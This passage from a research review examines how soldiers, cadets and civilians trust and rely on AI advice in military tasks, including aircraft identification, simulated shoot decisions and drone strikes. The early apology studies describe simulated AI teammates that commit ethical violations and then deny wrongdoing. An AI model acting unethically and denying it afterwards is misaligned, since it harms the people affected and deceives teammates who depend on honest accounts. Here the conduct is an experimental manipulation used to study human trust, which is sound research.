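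Fourteen interviews can show how some pilots think about the subject, but not how common their views are in the air force. The pilots were also predicting their own reactions, and someone who expects to be forgiving may feel differently after a machine she supervised kills the wrong people and she has to explain to an inquiry why she let it fly.

### Apologies after an unethical act

In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 40 teams, each with two people and one autonomous teammate, that carried out three simulated missions. During each mission, the machine did something ethical or unethical and then apologised or denied wrongdoing. Unethical acts lowered people's trust in both the machine and the team.

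In an earlier experiment, reported in Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an AI teammate's unethical conduct damaged trust in it on nearly every measure but had little effect on trust in the human teammate. Trust was not significantly related to individual performance. This differs from research in which the machine was incompetent. A person whose teammate keeps making mistakes has to check its work or do it herself, which may hurt her own performance. If the teammate is competent but behaves badly, she may think less of it and carry on as before.

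Focus groups in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* (Textor, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fit this explanation. The participants had just completed a team task with a simulated autonomous teammate that committed ethical violations and then offered an apology or a denial. They thought worse of the teammate and trusted it less, and neither the apologies nor the denials repaired the damage. But they felt that they could still trust it to do its tasks, which is close to the cadets' view of a robot that was good for intelligence but no authority on morals.

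People usually take an apology as evidence of regret and of an intention to behave differently. A machine's apology might fail because listeners who think it feels no regret hear only a sentence that someone programmed it to produce. A denial may be worse, because a teammate that behaves badly and then denies it gives people a second reason for distrust. The pilots' answers suggest that evidence of a change in the machine would have more effect than words. For example, a unit might put the machine through the same situation again and watch what it did. Neither the apologies nor the denials offered such evidence, so their failure does not show that moral trust is impossible to repair.

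Trust may be easier to repair when the machine has simply made a mistake. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) had one military and one civilian group search a house in an online simulation with an artificial teammate that gave wrong advice halfway through. The researchers tested an apology and a message about how uncertain the advice was. After an error, such a message helps people decide when to check the next piece of advice. There is no obvious equivalent for a machine that did something morally wrong while working exactly as its designers intended.

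Only the experiment on mistaken advice clearly included military participants. The published summaries of the three experiments on unethical teammates do not describe their participants as military. Kargarnovin and colleagues note that ethical breaches also eroded trust in studies built around drone operation and military simulations, but the participants in such studies are not necessarily soldiers. Soldiers have learned to keep working with people they dislike, so they might be more willing than civilians to go on using a machine after it acts unethically. They are also used to holding someone responsible for misconduct, so they might instead be quicker to demand its removal.

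The research also comes largely from the same people. Lopez, Textor and Schelble worked together on several of these studies, and Tossell, who led the research on cadets, co-wrote the focus-group study. The agreement between the cadets, the pilots and the focus groups is therefore less independent than it looks. Researchers who distinguish moral trust from trust in competence are likely to ask about both and notice the difference in the answers.

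### Feeling responsible for an attack

The pilots expected to feel responsible for an immature machine's conduct. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested how responsible people feel for their own decisions when a machine advises them. The participants, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies.

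An attack was clearly justified in some trials and clearly wrong in others. The remaining trials were moral dilemmas, in which an attack would eliminate enemies but put civilians or infrastructure at high risk, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from AI. After each decision they saw its outcome, good or bad, and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

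The participants attacked in 96 percent of the clearly justified trials, 2 percent of the clearly wrong ones and 60 percent of the dilemmas. Their average responsibility rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. The shorter time limit also lowered the average, from 73.3 to 70.8, and lowered it somewhat more in the dilemmas.

The six-point drop with AI was statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt strongly responsible. Salatino and colleagues do not report that AI or the time limit changed how often participants attacked. They suggest that the lower ratings support their expectation that time pressure would make people depend more on the machine, but a person can feel less responsible for a decision they would have made anyway.

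The result still matters when the moral ground for trusting decision support is that an officer makes the decision. If the advice makes that officer feel even slightly less accountable, the system weakens the safeguard that was supposed to justify using it. More accurate recommendations would not fix this and might make it worse, because people have less reason to question a system that is nearly always right.

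*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on cadets and officers, gives more reason for concern. Its drone task is so similar that the two papers may share participants, so they should not count as independent evidence. *Split-Second Decisions* adds trials in which the AI's suggestion was obviously wrong. With AI support, participants were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and a shorter time limit did not increase this effect. They felt less responsible when they worked with AI, especially under time pressure, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI gave bad advice.

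That adjustment may help little in practice. Participants in the experiment could tell that the advice was wrong because the researchers had made the errors obvious. An operator who follows a plausible recommendation to hit a house full of civilians has no such warning and may learn of the mistake only after the strike.

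## West Point cadets taking advice on identifying a target

When a machine's advice is plausible, a person can catch a mistake only by checking the evidence. In May 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a task that required such checking. The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy, read advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. In the results, released in April 2026, the cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as 702 young members of the public from nine countries did.

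Everyone answered both before and after the advice, so the experiment measured reliance by how their answers changed. It also included questions about attitudes to AI, so researchers can check whether people who say they trust AI rely on it more.

### One trial, step by step

The design comes from an earlier study of the public, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The comparison group is the 702 participants in that survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

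Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten more rounds, with either ten or seven seconds for each identification.

Suppose a cadet sees a partly hidden enemy aircraft and correctly identifies it as an enemy. She then reads a message saying that an AI algorithm has identified it as friendly and has "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". She is reminded of her first answer and asked for a final one.

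In other rounds the advice came from a human analyst, or the message described the adviser as still in testing and training. Software randomly chose who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was and whether the advice was correct. In about one in nine rounds, participants learned that their team could not reach them, so their first answer stood. The last five rounds were harder because one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture. Kahn's team therefore counted errors only in the five easier rounds.

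Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* describes the algorithm as a chatbot, but participants only read a sentence on a screen and did not converse with the algorithm. Its advice was right only about half the time, regardless of what they read about testing.

### How a changed answer counts as an error

The coding depends on the first answer, the advice and the final answer. For an enemy aircraft, the possibilities when the algorithm disagrees with the cadet are:

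| First answer | Algorithm's advice | Final answer | Coded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy (right) | Friendly (wrong) | Friendly (wrong) | Automation bias |
| Enemy (right) | Friendly (wrong) | Enemy (right) | Correct rejection |
| Friendly (wrong) | Enemy (right) | Friendly (wrong) | Algorithm aversion |
| Friendly (wrong) | Enemy (right) | Enemy (right) | Correct use |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four outcomes under other names. It adds that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree, because the person might have given the same answer without the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting how often people accept a machine's output has this problem. Researchers can avoid it by asking for an answer before showing the advice and counting only the cases where the two disagree.

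These labels describe outcomes, and a person can reason well and still end up in the first row. Suppose a cadet believes that she identifies 70 percent of aircraft correctly and that the algorithm identifies 90 percent. If their mistakes are independent, she should expect to be wrong while the algorithm is right in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 percent of rounds, and the reverse in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 percent. When they disagree, the probability that the algorithm is right is therefore

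0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

and she should change her answer. If the algorithm happens to be wrong this time, the experiment records automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn define the bias as relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, but participants had only the message about testing from which to judge how reliable it was.

Errors also differ in how blameworthy they are. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the bias weak when people follow a machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and strong when they follow it despite knowing of such evidence. It associates the weak kind with negligence. The cadets' answers cannot show whether an error came from weak bias, strong bias, or a cadet's uncertainty about what she had seen in ten seconds.

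### The cadets' errors and the public's

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from any source | 14% | 23% |
| Automation bias in easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Algorithm aversion in the same rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The difference in automation bias is statistically significant, and it remained so when Kahn's team adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. After adjustment, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3 percent for a cadet and 18.2 percent for a member of the public. These figures are about twice those in the table because they cover only the rounds in which the algorithm was wrong.

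Algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and its rate was almost the same in each. Kahn's team conclude that whatever protects cadets from following bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The published totals cast doubt on that conclusion. Kahn's team describe selecting rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the first answer. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions supplied AI advice, so the expected number of easier rounds with any AI advice is

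236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

which is very close to the published total of 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, only about half of it should have contradicted the cadets. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed.

If it does, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, read that the algorithm agreed, and kept her answer would count as averse to the algorithm. That would also explain why the two groups have such similar results. The algorithm was right in about half the rounds, so any group that rarely changes its answers will score a little under 50 percent.

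*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses measures that avoid this problem because they count only disagreements. In plain terms, they are:

- Use of right advice = mistakes corrected / (mistakes corrected + mistakes kept)
- Resistance to wrong advice = right answers kept / (right answers kept + right answers abandoned)

The cadets' responses to right and wrong advice can be roughly estimated. About 258 of the 516 recommendations should have been right. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, about 199 of these recommendations agreed with them. The other 59 gave the cadets a chance to correct a mistake, and they corrected about half. If their first answers were right 85 percent of the time, they had about 39 mistakes to correct and corrected three-quarters of them. On either assumption, they kept about 90 percent of their right answers when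 the advice was wrong.

The cadets probably erred more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, but the 44 percent rate does not reliably measure how often they did so. There is also no good evidence that they were as averse to the algorithm as the public was. The finding on automation bias is more reliable, because the public abandoned more right answers than the cadets did, even though, judging by practice scores, they had fewer to begin with.

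The experiment also leaves out errors of omission, such as failing to notice an enemy because the machine gave no warning. Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer.

### AI knowledge, experience and claims about testing

Kahn's team used an index from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Cadets averaged 0.41 and the public 0.25. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge alone. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the earlier survey.

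That survey suggests why the cadets' background in AI might matter. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know nothing about AI will be wary of it, those who know a little will be overconfident, and those who know a lot will be more discerning. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The pattern was similar for knowledge, familiarity and experience separately. The cadets' average on the index of AI background is well beyond the peak, although Kahn's team calculated the index slightly differently.

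A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, however, so this curve alone cannot show that experts use advice better. An analysis in Horowitz and Kahn's appendix gives stronger evidence by comparing how often people who did poorly when practicing corrected a mistake on the algorithm's advice with how often they abandoned a right answer. Corrections rose from about 50 percent of these changes among those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

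Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the message described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These rates are lower than the overall ones in the table, so the comparisons are more informative than the levels. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no significant difference to either group. Similarly, a robot and a person had almost the same influence on the cadets in Tossell's study. The apparent response to automation may therefore partly be a response to advice in general.

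Kahn's team see the cadets' sensitivity to testing as a sign of what West Point calls "justified confidence", meaning that people's expectations of a system match its accuracy. The cadets had good reason to prefer a tested adviser, but the match depends on the claim about testing being true, and in the experiment the tested algorithm was no more accurate than the untested one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a stricter standard, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A cadet who believes a supplier's false claims about testing would fail that standard, while the public, who ignored the claims, would be harder to mislead in this way.

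### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn's team suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at judging advice, but acknowledge that the study does not establish the cause. West Point's academic theme for 2024–25 was people and machines in war. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias among military personnel, though he thought the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

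The suggestion has some independent support. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners, and army and navy air defences, and argued that training, design and organisational processes can all reduce the bias. Still, Defense One's headline that cadets "can be trained" to evaluate AI better overstates the evidence, because no one trained some cadets and not others, or tested the same cadets before and after a course.

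Kahn's team found that background in AI did not predict automation bias, and that cadets remained much less prone to it than members of the public with similar scores on the study's index of AI background. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that greater knowledge of AI protected the cadets. But the index tests knowledge with just two questions, so it may have missed what the cadets had learned. They may equally have benefited from something other than AI education.

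One difference is that the cadets were much better at the task than the public, who scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to defer to almost any adviser. In the earlier survey, people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, while those who got none right did so more than 25 percent of the time. Kahn's team accounted for practice scores, but five aircraft are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely, so part of the gap between the cadets and the public may still reflect ability.

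The groups also differed in nationality, and the adjusted estimates do not control for country. West Point trains American officers, while the public sample came from nine countries whose attitudes to AI may differ. Comparing the cadets with American students of the same age would be more informative, but it would not remove selection effects, because West Point chooses its cadets and they may have been careful people before they arrived. They may also have tried harder on a military task.

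The public also answered three years before the cadets, in 2022, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. Kahn's team reply that the aircraft task needs no technical knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. Both points are fair, but using AI every day could change how readily people accept its advice even if they learn nothing about how it works. A recent Wharton business school experiment suggests that people now defer to chatbots a great deal. According to Romero (2026), in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, the researchers gave 1,372 people logic puzzles and an AI assistant whose answers they had secretly made right or wrong. Users followed the wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, according to Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*. The puzzles had tempting wrong answers, so that rate is not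 comparable with the one for aircraft, but it does make the 2022 figures a doubtful guide to the public today.

Even if training does explain the difference, that training may not have been only technical, since West Point also teaches the ethics of autonomous weapons. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes software being tested in a philosophy course there, which has cadets make tactical decisions and gives each decision an ethical score. The article appeared after the experiment, and the cadets who identified aircraft may never have used the software. But a cadet's caution about AI could come from lessons about responsibility as well as error rates.

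Nobody was at risk in the experiment, and wrong answers had no consequences. Horowitz and Kahn cite two real accidents from 2003, in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Fear of causing such deaths might make operators check more carefully, or fear of being attacked might make them accept a warning at once. Organisational practice also contributed to the accidents, because crews were used to relying on the automated settings. Kahn's team recognise that procedures could require people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. The cadets each decided alone, without such procedures, so the experiment cannot show how cautious they would remain under them.

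### What the "Trust in AI" score measures

After the aircraft task, participants rated seven statements that Kahn's team combined into a "Trust in AI" score. They concern quite different things:

- Organisations use AI unethically
- AI is sinister
- AI is dangerous
- AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans
- AI has many beneficial applications
- AI is exciting
- The respondent is interested in using AI in daily life

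The first statement expresses a moral judgement about how people use AI. The claim about accuracy is clearly instrumental. "Dangerous" could mean that AI fails or that people do wrong with it, and benefits can be moral or practical. Excitement and interest are not grounds for trust, because someone can be excited by a technology they would never rely on to identify an aircraft.

Cadets and the public had nearly the same average score, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but adding the answers together hides differences between the groups. The paper reports net agreement, the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree. Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans was −6.9 for cadets and +26.6 for the public. Cadets were also more inclined to call AI dangerous, at +36.2 compared with +16.2. Both answers should lower their trust. But cadets rejected the idea that AI is sinister,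 at −32.8 compared with +6.9 for the public, and were more enthusiastic about its benefits.

Six of the seven statements also appear in the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, as listed in *AI literacy as a potential mediator between attitude and self-efficacy*. According to the *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, the scale's developers score positive and negative attitudes separately and advise against combining them into a single total. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* provides some military evidence for this separation. It found that, in an undersea threat-detection task, trust in an automated aid fell with fatigue or use while distrust stayed the same. However, separating positive from negative attitudes would not separate moral grounds from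 instrumental ones, and it does not do so in the scale by Hadlington and colleagues either.

### Whether stated trust predicted reliance

After Kahn's team controlled for the other differences, people with higher scores for trust in AI were not significantly more likely to show automation bias by following its wrong advice. The estimated effect was close to zero, but the data were also consistent with a modest effect in either direction. The estimate covers only wrong advice and combines the two groups. The cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times, so a separate estimate for them would have been very imprecise.

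The earlier survey's results are less consistent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who trust AI more are more likely to act on its recommendations, and average switching rates in their plot rise from the lowest levels of trust. But their statistical models, which control for other characteristics, include a measure called "AI sentiment" that appears to be the same trust score. Unless they reversed its direction, greater trust was associated with slightly less switching in all four models, and the result was significant at the 5 percent level in only one. Claims about testing did make more difference to people with above-average trust. General trust may therefore have more effect on which advice people accept than on how much they accept.

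Moral grounds may still affect reliance. A cadet might reject advice because she morally objects to how organisations use AI, or accept it because she is excited about AI, and a combined score could hide both effects. All seven statements also concern AI in general. A cadet might distrust the companies that make AI and still think an algorithm is good at recognising wing tips.

Moral grounds also could have had little influence on the cadets' answers. The cadets had to identify an aircraft, not decide whether to shoot it down, and all they learned about the system from the messages was how well it had been tested. Testing is an instrumental ground, and cadets acted on it. To study both grounds, researchers could keep the claim about testing and add a moral fact that has no bearing on accuracy, such as whether an officer must answer for each identification. They could then ask cadets separately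 whether the algorithm is likely to be right and whether it is acceptable to use it. If the moral fact changed cadets' answers about acceptability but not how often they followed the advice, moral grounds would be affecting their support for the system without affecting their reliance on it.

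## AI advice in simulated decisions to shoot or strike

The West Point cadets only had to say which side an aircraft was on, but in experiments funded by an Australian Army research scheme, trainee officers watched a person approach their comrades and decided whether to shoot. Labels like those that AI puts on a video feed made no detectable difference to their decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. By contrast, in two American experiments on a simulated drone mission, most people changed their answers about whether a site held enemies or civilians when a robot's advice contradicted them, although the advice was random.

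### The Australian pilot study

Vision AI is software that finds objects in a video feed, draws a box around each one and names it. Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra began studying its effect on soldiers' decisions in 2023, using a commercial Australian system called Athena AI. The system could mark weapons and vehicles, as well as people with raised hands and protected symbols such as the red cross, according to the local news report *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023).

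In the experiment described in *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, a project poster by Molloy, Huybers and colleagues (2023), role players acted out scenes in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon system. An operator elsewhere watched the labelled picture and decided whether to press a fire button that did nothing. The poster also mentions that the software sometimes fails to recognise weapons painted in unusual colours, a likely source of wrong labels.

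Most participants were second- and third-year trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. McLaughlin reports that the researchers ran the scenarios without AI on one day and with it the next. If the same trainees took part on both days, practice could explain any change in their decisions. The researchers later wrote that the pilot suggested the labels had some influence on moral decisions, and they recommended a better-controlled experiment.

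### Two rounds of shooting or holding fire

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment, which tested 81 trainees from the academy in August and September 2024. Four said they had combat experience. Each trainee played a gunner who controls a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In the briefing, trainees learned that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

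Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. In half the clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a long-lens camera. In the others, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added mock labels in the style of Athena AI. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and the rest had none.

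The researchers counted it as correct to shoot someone carrying a rifle or gun and to hold fire on someone carrying a camera or phone. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a second account of the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain that they equated the ethically correct decision with what the laws of war and the rules of engagement required.

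After the first 54 trainees showed no response to the labels, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help. They darkened and blurred it for the remaining 27. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

| Footage | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
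| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these percentages to the cabin clips alone, but the percentages average to the totals for all the clips, so they almost certainly cover both sets.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often trainees followed a label that contradicted them. Let *a* be their accuracy without labels and *q* the share who give way when a label contradicts their own view. Correct labels repair some mistakes and incorrect labels create some, so

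accuracy with correct labels = a + (1 − a)q

accuracy with incorrect labels = a − aq

and the difference between the two is simply *q*. It was 2.7 percentage points in the clear footage and −2.8 in the blurred footage, with margins of error of about 8 and 12 points. The experiments therefore cannot rule out a small effect, but it is unlikely that trainees gave way much more than one time in ten.

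### How often the trainees shot unarmed people

The object in the person's hands mattered far more than the label. For the clear footage, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision about an incorrectly labelled person in military clothing at 94 percent if the person holds a rifle and 32 percent if the person holds a camera. For the blurred footage, the figures are 87 and 20 percent. Most trainees shot the person with the camera. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40*, a summary by the researchers, tentatively suggests that the trainees mistook the long lens for a rifle.

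This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that trainees hesitated to pull the trigger. They base this claim on a chart for which they report 96.1 percent correct decisions when the right choice was to hold fire and 68.9 percent when it was to shoot. If armed and unarmed people appeared equally often, as the design implies, these figures should average to the overall accuracy of 77.6 percent, but they average 82.5 percent.

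The chart's caption offers a better reading, because it says that the chart divides the results by what participants decided. In that case, 96.1 percent of decisions to hold fire were correct, but only 68.9 percent of the shots were. If *s* is the share of clips in which trainees fired, then

0.689s + 0.961(1 − s) = 0.776

and *s* is about 0.68. It follows that they shot about 94 percent of the armed people and 42 percent of the unarmed ones. The same calculation for the blurred footage gives 90 and 53 percent. These estimates fit the results for the camera, and they suggest that the trainees were too ready to fire.

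Correct labels could therefore have prevented many wrongful shootings, if the trainees had used them.

### Why the trainees may have ignored the labels

The labels did not deserve much attention. They were wrong as often as they were right, and a label like that carries no information about which of two objects a person is holding. For a label that is right with probability *p*, the odds that the object is what the label says should change as follows:

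new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

Suppose a trainee thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a man is holding a camera, and the label reads "rifle". If labels are right half the time, the label gives no information and she should still think 60 percent. If they are right 80 percent of the time, the chance that it is a camera falls to about 27 percent. The researchers suggest using 80 percent reliability in future experiments. Their results so far show that trainees disregarded worthless labels, but do not show whether they would disregard reliable ones.

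The trainees did not know the error rate when they began, but the briefing told them that labels could be wrong. Many said afterwards that once they had noticed a mistake, they did not trust the AI in later clips. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people may be more comfortable relying on their own eyes than on an unfamiliar technology. The trainees nearly always felt they had decided correctly, even when they had not, and they were more confident with the blurred footage, where they made more mistakes.

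The trainees' reports about the labels differ somewhat from their decisions. After clips with correct labels, 29.1 percent of answers in the clear round and 37.7 percent in the blurred round reported a positive effect on the decision. Reports that incorrect labels had a negative effect rose from 34.2 to 45.2 percent. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer from this that trainees relied more on the labels when they could see less, but the decisions give no evidence of it. Trainees may feel that a label helped because it agreed with what they already thought.

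The scenes were also rather easy in ways that blurring did not change. Some trainees found the pace too slow to feel urgent, and some complained that the enemy was always obvious. A gunner with two seconds to decide, or with ten people on the screen, might rely more on a label.

### From accurate information to ethical choices

Much of the moral case for decision support rests on the idea that people make better choices with better information. *Transcending weapon systems* (2024), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes such systems as meant to help commanders make faster and better-informed decisions. Optimists expect fewer civilian deaths as a result, while pessimists expect soldiers to defer to the machine, take less care because they can blame it, and gradually lose their skill in moral decision-making. Dobos and colleagues point out that both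 sides assume soldiers will pay attention to the system's advice.

If soldiers ignore the system, its accuracy makes no difference to whom they shoot. An army could buy software that distinguishes cameras from rifles perfectly and still kill the same photographers. Since the software would have no effects, the army could not cite them as a moral ground for trusting it. Poor software that everyone ignores would not corrupt anyone's judgement either. Dobos and colleagues therefore think both the hopes and the fears may be premature, at least for simple situations like the ones they filmed.

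Paying attention to accurate information is not enough for an ethical choice, because the information must also concern the fact on which the decision depends. The trainees' orders required them to judge hostile intent, but the labels only identified objects. The label "rifle" would be equally accurate for a man aiming at the patrol and a farmer carrying his rifle home. The scoring avoided this problem by treating everyone who produced a weapon as a legitimate target.

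People can also know all the relevant facts and still do wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe how Alexander Blackman, a British marine, shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and then told his teammates that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. Blackman knew who the man was and what the law said, so better image recognition could not have helped the prisoner.

### Two experiments with a random adviser

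Colin Holbrook and three colleagues published the American experiments in September 2024 in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In the first, 135 undergraduates took part for course credit. The second had 423 adults in the United States, whom the researchers recruited online and paid $4.50 each. Neither sample was military, although a few of the online participants may have served. The results are evidence of how members of the American public responded to AI by 2024, and Holbrook's team calls for studies of soldiers and police officers.

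In the simulation, a drone flew itself to 12 destinations. At each one, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol they remembered and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

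The robot disagreed with participants in half the trials, regardless of who was right. It had introduced itself as fallible and told them that the final decision was theirs. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been correct.

To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing.

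| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Acted against their first identification after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The last row covers people who fired although they had first seen allies, or withdrew although they had first seen enemies. The accuracy drops of 18.3 and 23.7 percentage points apply only to trials in which the robot disagreed. The students were right 72 percent of the time on their own, so when the robot contradicted them at random, it was usually wrong, and they would have been much more accurate if they had ignored it.

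Participants almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed, so being asked the same question twice does not explain the changes. Doubt seems to have mattered a good deal. Students who switched to the robot's answer after a disagreement had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their own. Those who switched were no more confident afterwards.

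### The effect of a humanlike robot

In the first experiment, some students sat near a life-sized humanoid robot that moved, changed its facial expression and talked to them. Others saw the same robot projected on a screen. The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to how often they changed their answers.

The second experiment compared three robots on a screen. Participants changed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanoid, 68.9 percent with a nonhumanoid machine that spoke the same way, and 65.1 percent with a similar machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. The difference between the talking robots and the text box was statistically significant but small, and it seems to have come from the conversation, since a human body added nothing to it. An army that replaced a talking assistant with plain text would remove very little of this deference.

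Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. The online participants also rated it as better at the task than themselves, at 3.8 compared with 2.9 out of 5. Belief in the robot's competence, an instrumental ground for trust, therefore predicted reliance, whereas the general "Trust in AI" score in the West Point experiment did not clearly do so. But participants rated the robot's intelligence after the task, and someone who had just followed it a dozen times might rate it as intelligent to make sense of having done so.

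### Why one group ignored the AI and the others deferred to it

| | Australian experiments | American experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | A person in view for about 20 seconds | Pictures shown for 0.65 seconds, then memory |
| Timing of the AI's input | On the screen before the decision | After a first answer |
| Signs that the AI was wrong | Participants could notice wrong labels | None |
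| Participants | Trainee officers | Students and online adults |
| Gave way when contradicted | Probably no more than about 10% | 58% and 67% |

The difference between the two countries may depend on whether participants could check the AI's input. The trainees could compare a label with the object it described and see that it was wrong, but the Americans had nothing left to compare the robot's answer with. The quality of the input cannot explain the difference, because it was worthless in both countries. A simple warning cannot explain it either, because the Americans also knew that their adviser could make mistakes. A warning may have little effect until people can see for themselves that the machine is wrong.

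Difficulty does not fully explain why people defer to AI advice. In the blurred cabin clips, 51 percent of the trainees' decisions were wrong, which is no better than chance, and the American students were right more often than that before they heard from the robot. By this measure the trainees needed help more, but the blurred footage evidently left them sure of themselves. A task probably makes people defer when it leaves them in doubt.

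The timing of the advice may also have contributed. A gunner can overlook a label that is on the screen from the start without deciding to ignore it. The robot waited for the participant's answer, contradicted it and then let the participant answer again, which made the disagreement impossible to miss. But the West Point experiment used a similar method, and its cadets seldom followed wrong advice, so this order of events cannot produce deference on its own.

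Military training might account for part of the gap, since the West Point cadets also resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But the trainees' readiness to shoot people with cameras does not suggest unusually careful judgement, and about half of the air force cadets in the study by Tossell and colleagues changed a moral answer after a robot's recommendation. The best explanation is probably that the trainees could see the AI's mistakes and trusted what they saw, while the American participants doubted their memories and could not tell when the AI was wrong. Researchers could test this by giving trainee officers the same clips but hiding the person after one second. If the trainees then followed the labels, training would not explain their earlier resistance.

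### Moral choices that depend on who is a threat

A soldier who would never knowingly shoot a civilian will still shoot one if she mistakes him for an enemy. Even a sound moral commitment doesn't prevent this, because how she acts on it depends on who she believes he is. An AI's advice can therefore matter more through its effect on that belief than through its effect on her values.

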